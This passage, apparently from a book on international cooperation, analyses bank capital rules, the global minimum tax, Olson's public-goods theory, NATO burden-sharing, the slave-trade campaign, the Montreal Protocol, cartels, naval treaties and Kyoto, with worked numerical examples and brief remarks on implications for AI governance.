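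The European Union has applied most of the 2017 package since January 2025 and is phasing in the limit on models. It postponed the rules on trading risk until January 2027 to avoid putting its banks at a disadvantage while American plans were unsettled. Britain delayed almost the whole package until January 2027, also citing uncertainty about the United States. It put off new rules on models for trading risk until 2028.

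In 2023 American regulators proposed rules that would have raised capital requirements significantly. The plan failed because members of Congress, the banking industry and some Federal Reserve governors opposed it, according to Mayer Brown's *US Banking Regulators Propose Reforms to Capital Requirements* (2026). In March 2026 the regulators published a replacement. The 2023 plan would have covered banks with at least $100 billion in assets, but the replacement raises that threshold to $700 billion, according to Simpson Thacher's *Basel III Endgame Evolution* (2026).

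The replacement would stop banks from using their own models for credit risk, according to RegAlert's *Regulatory Capital Rule* (2026). This would end one of the main ways large banks reduced their capital requirements. But the proposals would also lower requirements for banks of all sizes, according to the Oklahoma Bankers Association's *Regulators release proposals to ease bank capital requirements* (2026). In 2025, regulators adopted a separate rule that eased the largest banks' leverage requirement, which ignores risk weights, according to Regulatory Report's *Banking agencies ease leverage capital requirements for largest banks* (2025). That rule has been in force since April 2026.

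The regulators took comments on the March proposals until 18 June 2026. Fox Rothschild's *Federal Reserve and Banking Agencies Announce Sweeping Overhaul of Bank Capital Rules* says the final rules would take effect two calendar quarters after adoption, so they were unlikely to bind any bank before 2027. European and British regulators were adjusting their timetables to the American one, nearly four decades after the United States helped force Japan to accept bank capital rules.

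### A minimum tax on multinational companies

According to the Tax Foundation, the average corporate tax rate worldwide fell from about 40 per cent in 1980 to less than 24 per cent in the mid-2020s, mostly before 2010. Revenue held up better than rates, partly because governments allowed fewer deductions and company profits grew.

Countries compete for reported profits as well as for factories. A company can transfer a patent to a subsidiary in a low-tax country and have its other subsidiaries pay to use it, which moves profit there but few jobs. Thomas Tørsløv, Ludvig Wier and Gabriel Zucman estimated that multinationals shifted 36 per cent of the profits they made outside their home countries to tax havens in 2015.

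In 2021 more than 130 countries backed a minimum tax of 15 per cent on the profits of multinationals with annual revenue of at least €750 million. The OECD published model rules, known as Pillar Two, for each country to write into its own law. The minimum applies separately in each country where a company operates, so the company can't offset low taxes in one with high taxes in another.

Suppose a company has an affiliate with profits of 100 in a country that taxes them at 5 per cent. The affiliate pays 5, and the top-up needed to reach the minimum is

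$$(15\% - 5\%) \times 100 = 10.$$

Three rules determine who collects it. The low-tax country can claim the 10 itself through a domestic top-up tax. If it doesn't, the country where the parent company is based can collect it. If neither does, the backstop lets other countries where the group operates collect it. They divide it according to their shares of the group's employees and physical assets, so if one country has 60 per cent of these and another has 40 per cent, they get 6 and 4.

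| Who applies the top-up | Low-tax country collects | Parent's country collects | Other countries collect | Company pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Low-tax country | 15 | 0 | 0 | 15 |
| Parent's country | 5 | 10 | 0 | 15 |
| Other countries, under the backstop | 5 | 0 | 10 | 15 |

Once enough other countries apply the rules, the company pays 15 in tax wherever it reports the profit. The low-tax country can no longer attract it with a low rate, and if that country doesn't collect the top-up of 10, foreign governments will. So even a country that never agreed to the minimum does best to charge it.

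In the earlier example of two regions competing for factories, the first to cut its tax rate gained until the other followed, so a region would hold back only if it was patient enough to forgo that early gain. Under Pillar Two, a country gains nothing by undercutting the minimum, even in the first year.

Low-tax countries have largely acted as this arithmetic predicts. Ireland and Switzerland introduced domestic top-up taxes in 2024, and Singapore and the United Arab Emirates followed in 2025. Bermuda, which had no corporate income tax, introduced one of 15 per cent for large multinationals in 2025. EU members, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Canada and Australia were among those that adopted the parent-country rule.

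In January 2024, before the American exemption, the OECD estimated that the minimum tax would raise between $155 billion and $192 billion a year, or 6.5 to 8.1 per cent of all corporate tax revenue. There is still little evidence of how much it has raised, because most companies' first returns, for 2024, were not due until the middle of 2026.

### Carve-outs and refundable credits

Countries can still compete above the floor, since a country that charges 25 per cent can cut its rate a long way before reaching it. They can also compete below it, because the rules exempt some of a company's profit from the top-up, equal in the long run to 5 per cent of its payroll and physical assets in the country. If the affiliate has a payroll of 200 and buildings worth 100, 15 of its profit is exempt, and the top-up falls from 10 to 8.5. The exemption protects investment in factories, but it also lets countries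 keep using low taxes to attract them.

Tax credits offer a bigger opening. Suppose a country taxes the affiliate at 15 per cent and then gives it a credit of 10. If the credit only reduces the tax bill, the effective rate is 5 per cent and the company owes a top-up of 10. If the country has to pay any unused part of the credit in cash, the rules count the credit as income. The company then has profits of 110 and taxes of 15, so the top-up is only

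$$0.15 \times 110 - 15 = 1.5.$$

The company keeps 8.5 of the 10. Governments can therefore charge the minimum rate and hand back much of the money, much as banks could meet the 8 per cent ratio while taking more risk. But a subsidy costs the government money, whereas a low tax rate on profits from abroad could bring in revenue it would otherwise never have received.

In January 2026, a package of changes relaxed the global minimum tax's treatment of some incentives tied to real activity. JD Supra's *What a relief* says the aim was to treat refundable and non-refundable incentives more alike. That removes an arbitrary distinction, but it also gives countries more ways to compete.

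### The exemption for American companies

The United States supported the plan in 2021 but never enacted the model rules. It already had its own minimum tax on foreign profits, which doesn't qualify as a parent-country rule, according to Fenwick's *What OECD's Pillar Two Side-by-Side Safe Harbor Means for US Multinationals*. Unlike Pillar Two, the American tax combines profits from different countries. Suppose an American company has profits of 100 taxed at 5 per cent in one country and another 100 taxed at 25 per cent elsewhere. Its average rate is 15 per cent, so it would probably owe nothing more under the American tax, while Pillar Two would charge 10 on the low-taxed profits.

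Under the backstop, other countries could have taxed American companies on such profits. The Trump administration rejected this, and in 2025 Congress considered a provision that would have raised taxes on investors from countries whose taxes it regarded as unfair. In June the G7 governments reached an understanding to exempt American groups from both the parent-country rule and the backstop, and Congress dropped the provision. The United States had weakened the minimum tax by using access to its market, the same leverage it had used in 1987 to establish a bank capital rule.

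In January 2026 the OECD announced that 147 countries and jurisdictions had accepted the exemption. The official reason, according to Mayer Brown's *OECD Pillar Two Side-by-Side System and New Safe Harbors* (2026), is that American law already taxes domestic and foreign profits robustly enough. Other countries can apply for the same treatment, but only the United States qualified at first, according to RSM. EY (2026) notes that American companies still have to pay domestic top-up taxes, so a low-tax country that has one can still collect the tax from them.

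RegFollower reports that critics say the exemption favours powerful multinationals, locks in billions in lost revenue and shifts the momentum for reform to the United Nations. In *The OECD's "Side-by-Side" System Preserves, But Weakens, the Global Minimum Tax*, Milin and Georges accept that the exemption weakens the minimum tax but prefer it to abandoning the tax.

Whether the design survives depends largely on whether countries keep their domestic top-up taxes. Before the exemption, a low-tax country that repealed its top-up tax would have lost the revenue to other governments. Now no other government can collect that revenue from American companies under Pillar Two, so repeal could once again attract their profits.

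Suppose a country hosts one American-owned affiliate and one German-owned affiliate, each with profits of 100. With a domestic top-up, it collects 30. If it repeals the top-up for both, it collects 10, while Germany collects another 10 from its own company. The low-tax country would have to attract four more American affiliates of the same size to make up the lost 20. If it had hosted only the American affiliate, two more would be enough. The temptation to repeal is greatest for countries that depend heavily on American companies, and it would grow if a neighbour repealed first.

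European companies may also demand the same treatment. In a country without a domestic top-up, a German group still pays 15 per cent while an American rival may pay less. Each further exemption would give countries less reason to keep their domestic top-ups.

The exemption has left a large gap in the system, but the system has survived so far. Countries that had adopted the rules committed to the new package, which keeps domestic top-up taxes in place, and agreed to review its effects by 2029. But the exemption covers only financial years starting in 2026 or later, so tax returns can't yet show how much profit American companies will move in response.

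### What the two cases share

In both cases, the countries that set the minimum standard could enforce it on companies, without having to inspect foreign regulators or tax officials. A supervisor in New York could examine a Japanese bank's branch there, and a German tax office can tax a German parent company if its foreign affiliates pay less than the minimum. Companies could avoid the rule only by giving up a market or home base they valued. Control over the supply of advanced AI chips might offer similar leverage.

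Staying below the floor also became harder as more countries adopted it. A bank could do without one financial centre more easily than without two, and a company has fewer places to escape a top-up tax when more countries can collect it. The first few large members therefore mattered more than universal agreement, and holdouts had a self-interested reason to join. That reason was stronger for the tax rules, because countries that refused would lose revenue, while the pressure to adopt the Basel rules came partly from concern for reputation.

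The minimum capital requirement and the minimum tax rate each needed a precise measure, and banks and governments then competed on what that measure left out. Risk weights and refundable tax credits both made it possible to meet the required percentage while avoiding some of its cost. Officials have to keep revising such a measure, and each revision reopens the bargaining over who will bear the cost.

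Threatening to restrict market access also works poorly against the country with the largest market. Japan needed its banks to keep their access to New York, but few countries were willing to risk a tax dispute with the United States to keep American companies under the minimum tax.

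## When one large actor pays: privileged groups and leading states

The size of the American market helped the United States weaken the global minimum tax. Size can also make a country more willing to pay for something that benefits everyone, because its own share of the benefit may cover the whole cost. The economist Mancur Olson set out the condition for this in 1965.

### Olson's condition

Suppose a lighthouse costs 10 and is worth a total of 30 to a group of shipowners. An owner who gets a fraction $F$ of the benefit will pay for it alone if

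$$30F > 10, \quad \text{that is, if } F > \tfrac{1}{3}.$$

Olson called a group privileged if at least one member gains enough from a shared good to pay for all of it alone. An owner with 40 per cent of the ships, for example, gains 12 from a lighthouse, pays the full cost of 10 and ends up 2 ahead. Six others with 10 per cent each gain 3 apiece and pay nothing. The small owners have 60 per cent of the ships but get 18 of the net gain of 20. Olson described this as the exploitation of the great by the small, although the small owners only let the large one pay.

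The large owner also spends too little. Say a brighter lamp costs another 10 and is worth another 15 to the group. The large owner gains only 6 from it, so he doesn't buy it. If the owners split the cost of the lamp in proportion to their ships, he would pay 4 for a gain of 6 and each small owner would pay 1 for a gain of 1.5, so they would all want it.

If the largest owner has only 30 per cent of the ships, he gains 9, which is less than the lighthouse costs, so nobody builds it alone. A few owners might still agree to share the cost. In a group so large that nobody notices one member's contribution, Olson expected no lighthouse unless someone could force members to pay or reward those who did. The same calculation applies to any large beneficiary, including a country deciding whether to lead on AI safety.

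### Who pays for NATO

*An Economic Theory of Alliances* (Olson and Zeckhauser, 1966) applied this reasoning to military spending. Suppose that without an alliance, Big Atlantis would buy 100 units of defence and Little Atlantis would buy 30. If they become allies and the same forces protect both, Little Atlantis already has more defence than it would pay for, so it buys none. In practice it would probably put some of the money it saves back into defence, which makes the split less extreme. Big Atlantis can't easily threaten to disarm, because it would lose more than its ally.

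The theory predicts that larger allies will spend a larger share of their income on defence. Olson and Zeckhauser compared 14 NATO members in 1964, whose defence spending ranged from 9 per cent of national product in the United States to 1.7 per cent in Luxembourg. The rank correlation between economic size and the share spent on defence was 0.49, where 1 would be a perfect match. The main exception was Portugal, which had the second-smallest economy but the second-highest share, 7.7 per cent. Much of that spending served Portugal's own aim of defeating an independence movement in Angola. Without Portugal, the correlation would have been about 0.73.

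NATO paid for shared depots and pipelines differently, by charging each member an agreed percentage of any new spending. Here the smaller countries paid a larger share of their income than the bigger ones did, as the lamp example suggests. This comparison is more convincing than the main test because the same countries behaved differently when the rule for sharing costs changed. But most of the depots and pipelines were in the smaller countries, which eventually got to keep them.

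Later data fit the theory less well. The United States has about 52 per cent of the alliance's GDP, according to The Brussels Times' *Big rise in defence spending by NATO members in 2025*. Middle East Online's *NATO sees sharp increase in Europe and Canada’s defence spending* reports that the United States accounted for around 60 per cent of defence spending in 2025, when the alliance spent 2.77 per cent of its GDP on defence. These figures imply that the United States spent about 3.2 per cent of its GDP and the other members about 2.3 per cent on average. But Poland, Lithuania and Latvia, which are much smaller and close to Russia, each spent more than 3.5 per cent. Pedersen, Ohrt and Svendsen (2023) found no support for the claim that the size of a member's economy determines the share of GDP it spends on defence.

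Olson and Zeckhauser had allowed for this, since their theory depends on how much a country values defence, and a country on the enemy's border may value it more. That makes the theory more realistic but harder to refute, because any country that spends heavily can be said to value defence highly. Zeckhauser later gave the oil cartel OPEC as another example, in which Saudi Arabia, the largest producer, had to cut production disproportionately to keep the price up.

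### Does the world economy need a leader?

In *The World in Depression* (1973), the economist Charles Kindleberger argued that the slump of the 1930s was so deep and long because no country was stabilising the world economy. A leader would have kept its market open to other countries' goods, continued lending abroad and supplied cash during banking panics. Britain had done this before 1914 but could no longer afford to, and the United States, which had the money, raised its tariffs in 1930 instead. Political scientists developed the argument into hegemonic stability theory, which holds that an open world economy needs one dominant state.

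The theory rests on very few cases, mainly Britain in the nineteenth century and the United States after 1945. In 1985 the political scientist Duncan Snidal also challenged its logic, arguing that a few large states could together replace a single leader. In the earlier example, the good costs 10 and is worth 30. If two countries each get a quarter of that benefit, or 7.5, neither will pay alone, but each ends up 2.5 ahead if they split the cost. Neither can leave the other to pay, because the good needs both. A third country of the same size could make agreement harder, since any two of the three could pay and each would like to be the one that doesn't.

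Robert Keohane had made a different objection in *After Hegemony* in 1984, arguing that international institutions are easier to maintain than to create, so they can survive the decline of the state that built them. They give governments information about what others are doing, and a government that breaks one agreement may find it harder to get the next. The International Monetary Fund and the postwar trade rules, for example, continued after the United States stopped exchanging dollars for gold in 1971. Such institutions help most when members are willing to cooperate but unsure of one another. They can't by themselves replace a leader's money or navy.

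### Britain's campaign against the slave trade

Britain had little material reason to lead the fight against the Atlantic slave trade. Kaufmann and Pape's *Explaining Costly International Moral Action* (1999) reports that British ships carried 52 per cent of the enslaved people transported between 1791 and 1805. British colonies, which relied on slave labour, grew 55 per cent of the world's sugar. Parliament banned the British trade in 1807 and expected other countries to follow.

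Most other slave-trading governments agreed in principle to stop the slave trade but did little. Britain therefore tried to buy treaties. It paid Portugal 300,000 pounds in 1815 to compensate for captured ships, and in 1817 promised Spain 400,000 pounds in return for a ban. It also wanted each country to let British warships search its merchant ships, let joint courts try the captured crews, and allow the seizure of ships fitted out for slaves even if none were on board. Many governments suspected a British plan to control the seas. Slave traders could also escape most treaties by flying another country's flag, often the American one.

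Britain's navy kept fewer than ten ships off West Africa before 1835 and about thirty from 1844 to the early 1850s. At their peak, anti-slavery patrols took up more than 14 per cent of the fleet, according to Marginal Revolution's *The British War on Slavery* (2025). They captured some 1,600 ships and freed about 150,000 people. But traders shipped about 2.1 million people across the Atlantic between 1811 and 1850 alone. Britain also undermined its own effort in 1846 by removing the extra duty on foreign sugar, which increased the demand for slaves in Brazil and Cuba.

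Britain used force when treaties failed. In 1839 Parliament authorised the navy to search Portuguese ships without Portugal's consent, and in 1845 it did the same for Brazilian ships. In 1850 British warships entered Brazilian harbours and burned slave ships, and within months Brazil was enforcing its own ban on the slave trade. Brazil's enforcement did more to reduce the trade than the patrols had, because it closed the largest remaining market. Cuba banned further slave imports in 1867.

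Kaufmann and Pape estimate that about 5,000 Britons died in the campaign, mostly from disease, and that it cost 1.78 per cent of national income a year for sixty years. (The items in their table add up to 1.95 per cent. They may have left lost exports to West Africa out of the total, since that item equals the difference.) The patrols, diplomacy and courts account for only 0.05 per cent of national income. Most of the rest is business that Britain lost by giving up the slave trade and letting its sugar colonies decline. The total therefore includes the cost of Britain's own abolition as well as that of making others stop, and it depends on how much trade Britain would otherwise have kept.

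They attribute Britain's persistence to domestic politics. The campaign's core supporters were Dissenters (Protestants outside the Church of England), many of whom believed that God would punish the nation for slavery. After the electoral reform of 1832, Dissenters made up about 21 per cent of voters. The gap between the two main parties was only 4 to 16 per cent of the vote in the elections from 1835 to 1857, so a government that offended the Dissenters risked losing power.

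Kaufmann and Pape also suggest that acting alone may have strengthened Britain's resolve, because governments in a joint effort worry about paying more than their share. Kaufmann and Pape chose this case because it was the most expensive moral campaign they could find, so we can't infer from it how often a committed minority produces such a result. The case also doesn't fit Olson's condition in terms of money. Britain lost money by leading, but enough voters cared about the outcome to make politicians accept the loss.

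### The Montreal Protocol

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, were cheap, non-toxic gases used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which blocks ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978. In 1985 British scientists reported a large seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica. Twenty-four countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987. It required rich countries to halve their CFC use by the end of the century.

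The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated what the protocol's cuts would be worth to the United States, mostly in cancer deaths avoided. Barrett gives the figures in *Environment and Statecraft*.

| Billions of 1985 dollars | Benefit to the US | Cost to the US |
|---|---|---|
| The US cuts alone | 1,373 | 21 |
| All parties to the protocol cut | 3,575 | 21 |

Cutting emissions unilaterally would have been worthwhile for the United States even if the agency had overstated the benefit fiftyfold, so the group was privileged in Olson's sense. The United States still wanted a treaty because other countries' cuts were worth another 2.2 trillion dollars to it, at no cost. James Murdoch and Todd Sandler argued in 1997 that many countries had reduced their emissions before the protocol required it, as one would expect if they were acting in their own interests. If so, the treaty may have contributed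 less to the first round of cuts than it seems.

DuPont, which made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, had long opposed limits on them, but in 1986 it came out in favour of international limits. It faced the prospect of new American rules that would not bind its foreign rivals, and it could sell more expensive substitutes only if regulation took cheap CFCs off the market. DuPont had only just restarted its research on substitutes, after shelving it a few years earlier, though European producers suspected that it had one ready.

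In early March 1988 DuPont's chairman refused a request from three senators to stop making CFCs. Later that month an international panel of scientists reported that ozone was also declining over the populated northern hemisphere, and within days the company announced that it would phase out CFCs. The timing suggests that the science mattered, even if DuPont also expected to profit.

### How a trade ban changed the game

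Countries that stayed out of the Montreal Protocol could still benefit from the ozone layer and might attract CFC factories from countries that joined. The protocol therefore banned members from trading CFCs, or products containing CFCs, with non-members. Barrett argues that this turned a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game, in which each country prefers to join if enough others do.

Suppose ten equal countries each have to pay 6 to give up CFCs, and each country that does so provides a benefit of 2 to every one of the ten, itself included. Joining an agreement to give them up then leaves a country 4 worse off, however many others have joined. Now suppose members stop trading with outsiders, and each country, member or outsider, loses 1 for every country it no longer trades with.

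| Other members | Join, no ban | Stay out, no ban | Join, with ban | Stay out, with ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4 | 0 | −13 | 0 |
| 6 | 8 | 12 | 5 | 6 |
| 7 | 10 | 14 | 8 | 7 |
| 9 | 14 | 18 | 14 | 9 |

A country always does better by staying out if there is no trade ban. With the ban, it does better by joining once seven others have, but joining first is even worse than it would be without the ban. The protocol dealt with this by taking effect only after at least 11 countries with two-thirds of the world's consumption had ratified it. Members also had to be willing to carry out the ban even though it hurt their own trade. Barrett thought the threat was credible because the ban also kept CFC production from moving to non-members.

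Poorer countries also objected that rich ones had caused most of the damage. The protocol gave them ten extra years, but China and India stayed out until the parties agreed in 1990 to create a fund that would pay the extra cost of switching. Its first budget was 160 million dollars over three years, rising to 240 million if both countries joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. The fund has since received more than 4 billion dollars. It worked together with the ban, as payments and trade controls had worked together in the seal treaty.

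Every country had ratified the protocol by 2009, and its members have since phased out about 99 per cent of the ozone-depleting substances it controls. A United Nations assessment in 2022 projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world and by about 2066 over Antarctica. There has been some cheating. In 2018 scientists found that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions soon fell again. The protocol also had the advantage that a few companies made most CFCs and could make the substitutes too.

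### When leadership becomes coercion

A leader that pays for a public good leaves other countries better off than they were, but one that threatens them may not, even if they give in. Some scholars say Japan was left no better off when it gave in over bank capital. The right comparison is with a country's position before the leader acted. In the trade-ban example, a country gets 0 with no treaty and 14 as a member. As the only outsider, it would get 18 without the ban but 9 with it. The ban ends its free ride, but the country is still better off than it was with no treaty.

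Brazil's government and slave owners, by contrast, lost from the British attacks of 1850. But Africans whom traders would otherwise have enslaved stood to gain the most, and nobody had asked for their consent to the trade. A test that compares only the interests of governments would therefore give the wrong answer here. The use of coercion also depends on power, not just principle. Britain attacked Brazilian ports but stopped searching ships under the American flag when the United States objected. *Myths and lessons of liberal intervention* concludes from the campaign that liberal states should use force sparingly, though the alternatives are probably not easy.

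### When the leader withdraws

If the large shipowner stops paying for the lighthouse, it goes dark unless others can agree to share the cost. Britain's patrols were similar, since no other country was ready to take them over when Parliament debated ending them in 1850. An agreement like the Montreal Protocol is more likely to survive the loss of a member. If one of the ten countries in the example leaves, nine remain, and each still does better by staying. Losing the United States would do more damage to the real protocol, because the country is a larger trading partner than most and a major contributor to the fund.

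In the alliance example, if Big Atlantis left, Little Atlantis would lose 100 units of defence and start buying 30 of its own. A believable threat to leave might therefore make Little Atlantis spend more in advance. Donald Trump has hinted that the United States could leave NATO. In 2025 the allies pledged to spend 3.5 per cent of GDP on defence by 2035, plus 1.5 per cent on related areas, according to CSIS's *What Does NATO Defense Spending Look Like Heading into the Ankara Summit?* (2026). Euronews (2026) reports that European members raised their spending by 14 per cent in 2025.

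Fear of Russia would have pushed spending up anyway, so it's hard to tell how much the American threat contributed. A target also gives governments a reason to count as much as they can as defence spending. NATO has asked the Czech Republic, Slovenia and Albania to resubmit some of their figures because of doubts that they had met even the old 2 per cent target, according to The National's *Which Nato allies spend the most on defence* (2026). And the pledge leaves the original incentive in place, because each country still pays the full cost of its own forces and shares the protection with 31 others.

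## Agreements that collapsed, and why

Törbel's grazing rules, the seal treaty and the Montreal Protocol are famous partly because they worked. Researchers write less about agreements that achieved little, so a list of well-known cases makes escape look easier than it is. Broad surveys of treaties and cartels give a better idea of how often agreements succeed.

### How often treaties work

In 2022 the global health researcher Steven Hoffman and colleagues published the first systematic review of what treaties achieve. They found 224 studies that measured a treaty's effects and pooled the results of the 82 best. Treaties on trade and finance had usually achieved their aims. *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, a summary by two of the reviewers, Poirier and Hoffman, reports that treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, the sea and security had, on the whole,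 no measurable effect.

In treaties outside trade and finance, enforcement, such as financial sanctions or expulsion, was the only design feature associated with better results. Complaint procedures, oversight and transparency made no detectable difference. This fits the earlier condition for deterrence, $p \times L > G$, because even a high chance of detection doesn't deter a cheat who loses nothing when caught.

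But governments choose which treaties include penalties, and they may accept penalties mostly where they expect to comply anyway. Suppose eight of ten treaties on easy problems succeed, two of ten on hard problems succeed, and penalties make no difference in either group. If governments put penalties in eight of the easy treaties and two of the hard ones, about seven in ten treaties with penalties will succeed, compared with about three in ten without them.

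The review also left out treaties between only two countries, including both missile treaties described earlier. The pooled studies covered just 53 of the more than 250,000 treaties in existence, according to a Nautilus interview with one of the researchers. And a study that compares members with non-members can't detect the effect of a treaty that every country has joined.

### How long cartels last

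Members of a price cartel face a similar trap, usually without a court to enforce their agreement. *What Determines Cartel Success?* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2006) surveys research on hundreds of cartels. Their average lifetime ranged from 3.7 to 10 years across samples. About half lasted less than five years, and many broke up within a year, but between 12 and 37 per cent lasted ten years or more.

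The table compares the causes of breakdown in 71 international cartels from 1920 to 1939 with those in detailed histories of 19 industries, which include 50 separate cartels.

| Main cause of breakdown | International cartels, per cent | Industry histories, per cent |
|---|---|---|
| Cheating | 24, including disputes over terms | Under 10 |
| Disputes over terms | Counted with cheating | About 25 |
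| New competitors | 16 | Just over 33 |
| War and other outside shocks | 42 | 15 (war only) |
| Prosecution | 18 | Just over 10 |

The histories can separate secret cheating from open disputes, which the larger sample can't, and they suggest that secret cheating seldom ends a cartel. However, researchers tend to choose cartels with long or interesting histories, and prosecutors choose many of the others. Cartels that were never discovered are missing from both the histories and the larger sample.

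Monitoring may still be important even though cheating accounts for only a small share of the collapses. Levenstein and Suslow found that successful cartels put a lot of effort into monitoring, for example by selling through a joint agency or reporting their sales to an outside firm. States that can't monitor one another may never sign an agreement, in which case their failure to cooperate isn't counted among the treaties that collapsed.

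### The naval treaties

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan all planned to build new battleships. Japan spent almost a third of its government budget on its navy in 1921. At a conference in Washington that November, US Secretary of State Charles Evans Hughes offered to scrap 30 battleships and battlecruisers, including 15 still under construction, if Britain and Japan made similar cuts. Three months later, five countries agreed on limits.

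| | Battleships and battlecruisers, tons | Aircraft carriers, tons |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| Britain | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| Japan | 315,000 | 81,000 |
| France | 175,000 | 60,000 |
| Italy | 175,000 | 60,000 |

They also agreed to build almost no new battleships for ten years, and none above 35,000 tons.

Japan had wanted 70 per cent of the American tonnage but got 60. Its naval planners thought that a fleet attacking across the Pacific had to be at least 1.5 times as large as the defending fleet. At 70 per cent, the American fleet would be 1.43 times as large as Japan's, and at 60 per cent it would be 1.67 times. American codebreakers had read the Japanese delegation's telegrams and knew that Tokyo would settle for 60. In return for Japan accepting the lower figure, the United States and Britain promised not to build new fortifications in much of the western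 Pacific, including the Philippines and Hong Kong.

American and Japanese naval spending each fell by roughly half within a few years, though the United States was also winding down its wartime programmes. Nobody can say exactly how much the treaty saved, because parliaments might have refused to pay for some of the planned ships.

The treaty limited each cruiser to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns, but not how many a country could build. All five navies began building cruisers as large as the rules allowed. Spending on these cruisers reduced the treaty's savings but didn't erase them. Britain paid about 2 million pounds for a large cruiser, compared with about 7.5 million for the battleship *Nelson*, which the treaty had allowed as an exception.

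An attempt to limit cruisers failed at Geneva in 1927 because Britain wanted many small ones to protect its trade routes, while the United States wanted fewer, larger ones. In London in 1930, those two countries and Japan agreed to limit cruisers, destroyers and submarines. France and Italy joined them in extending the pause in battleship building to the end of 1936, but stayed out of the new limits because Italy insisted on equality with France.

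The London treaty allowed Japan about 70 per cent of the American tonnage in these smaller ships overall, but only 60 per cent in the largest cruisers. Prime Minister Hamaguchi Osachi ratified it over the naval staff's objections. A nationalist shot him that November, and he died the following year. In 1932 naval officers killed another prime minister, Inukai Tsuyoshi. The navy then forced out many of the admirals who had supported the treaties.

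In December 1934 Japan gave two years' notice that it would end the Washington treaty. It demanded the same limit as the United States and Britain, and it walked out of the next conference in January 1936 when they refused. The others agreed to limit the size of new ships but not the number. In November 1937 Japan began building the *Yamato*, a battleship of about 65,000 tons.

Japan lost the protection the ratio had given it. Admiral Katō Tomosaburō, who accepted 60 per cent in 1922, had understood that Japan would fall further behind the United States in an unlimited race. In 1940 Congress authorised a 70 per cent expansion of the American navy, which Japan could not match.

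### Kyoto

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 required industrialised countries to cut their greenhouse gas emissions to an average of about 5 per cent below the 1990 level from 2008 to 2012. It set no targets for China, India or other developing countries. The US Senate had voted 95 to 0 against accepting such a treaty, and the United States never ratified it.

The penalty for missing a target was also weak. A country that exceeded its target by 10 units had to cut an extra 13 in the next period. But countries negotiated their own targets for that period, so a government could ask for a limit 13 units higher or refuse to take on another target.

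Under the Kyoto Protocol, Canada had promised to cut its emissions to 6 per cent below the 1990 level, but by 2009 they were about 17 per cent above it. A government that disliked the protocol had taken office in 2006. In December 2011 it gave a year's notice of withdrawal, and said that buying enough emission permits to comply would cost about 14 billion Canadian dollars. The withdrawal took effect 16 days before the commitment period ended, and Canada paid no penalty.

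The countries that stayed in the Kyoto Protocol met their targets, some by buying permits. In 2012 the economists Rahel Aichele and Gabriel Felbermayr estimated that having a target reduced a country's domestic emissions by about 7 per cent. They found no reduction in the emissions caused by what its people consumed, because imports had replaced some domestic production.

The Paris Agreement of 2015 attracted far more participants by letting each country choose its own target, without penalties. *Pledge-and-Review Bargaining* (Harstad, 2020) presents a model that jointly explains participation, enforcement and how each agreement set its targets. Most Paris members missed even the February 2025 deadline for submitting new plans, and only 57 of 194 had submitted them by that September, according to *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026).

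### Six causes of failure

Several causes often weaken the same agreement, and some of them reduce its value without ending it.

| Cause | Naval treaties | Kyoto | Other agreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undetected cheating | Some Japanese and Italian cruisers exceeded the weight limit | Little sign of it | The secret Soviet biological weapons programme |
| Entry by outsiders | Germany rebuilt its navy | Emissions grew in countries without targets | New producers undercut American salt cartels |
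| Competition moving elsewhere | Navies built more cruisers | Imports replaced domestic production | Cigarette companies turned to discounts |
| A change in relative power | Japan demanded equality | China became the largest emitter | Mackerel moved into Icelandic waters |
| Domestic political change | Opponents of limits took over Japan's navy | Canada's new government disliked the protocol | The Trump administration rejected the global minimum tax |
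| Technical change | Aircraft carriers overtook battleships | None that was decisive | Four cartels, including one in nitrate, lost out to new technology |

Cheating did little to end either the naval treaties or Kyoto. Japan and Canada left openly, after giving the required notice. The overweight cruisers gave Japan and Italy a small advantage, but the other powers knew about the larger dispute over Japan's share of naval tonnage.

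Power and domestic politics are harder to separate in Japan's case. Japan had built up to its limits by the early 1930s while the United States had not, so the Japanese fleet was stronger relative to the American one than the ratio implied. In March 1934 Congress authorised enough ships to reach the American limits, which threatened that advantage. But American industry was still many times larger than Japan's, so the change in who controlled the navy explains more than any change in what Japan could gain from a race.

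An agreement can survive some changes in power if it has a way to adjust members' shares without renegotiating everything. In the citric acid cartel of the 1990s, a company that sold more than its quota had to buy acid the next year from a member that had sold less than its quota. In *Breaking up is Hard to Do*, Levenstein and Suslow found that cartels with a plan for handling changes in demand were significantly less likely to break up. Cartels that retaliated against suspected cheats were more likely to break up, perhaps because retaliation does damage or because only troubled cartels need it. The naval treaties had no plan for adjustment, so changing the ratio required a new conference, and Britain and the United States did not want to give up their advantage.

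### Leaving by the rules

Most treaties let a member withdraw, often after a waiting period and with advance notice. *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement* (2020) gives two reasons why such a clause may attract members. A government is less afraid to join if it can leave when circumstances change, and a long notice period protects it from another member's sudden departure.

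| Treaty | Earliest withdrawal | Notice | Who gave notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington naval treaty | End of 1936 | Two years | Japan, 1934 |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | Any time | Three months | North Korea, 1993 and 2003 |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty | Any time | Six months | United States, 2001 |
| Kyoto Protocol | After three years | One year | Canada, 2011 |
| Paris Agreement | After three years | One year | United States, 2019 and 2025 |
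| Montreal Protocol | After four years | One year | Nobody |

Requiring notice removes the profit from leaving an agreement by surprise. Suppose one of the two paint makers has to give a year's notice before it cuts safety spending. It earns 3 during that year, while its rival prepares to cut on the same day. From then on each earns 1, so the firm that leaves never earns the 5 it could have made by cutting alone. Britain used Japan's notice to prepare in this way, and it began building two battleships on 1 January 1937, the first day after the limits expired.

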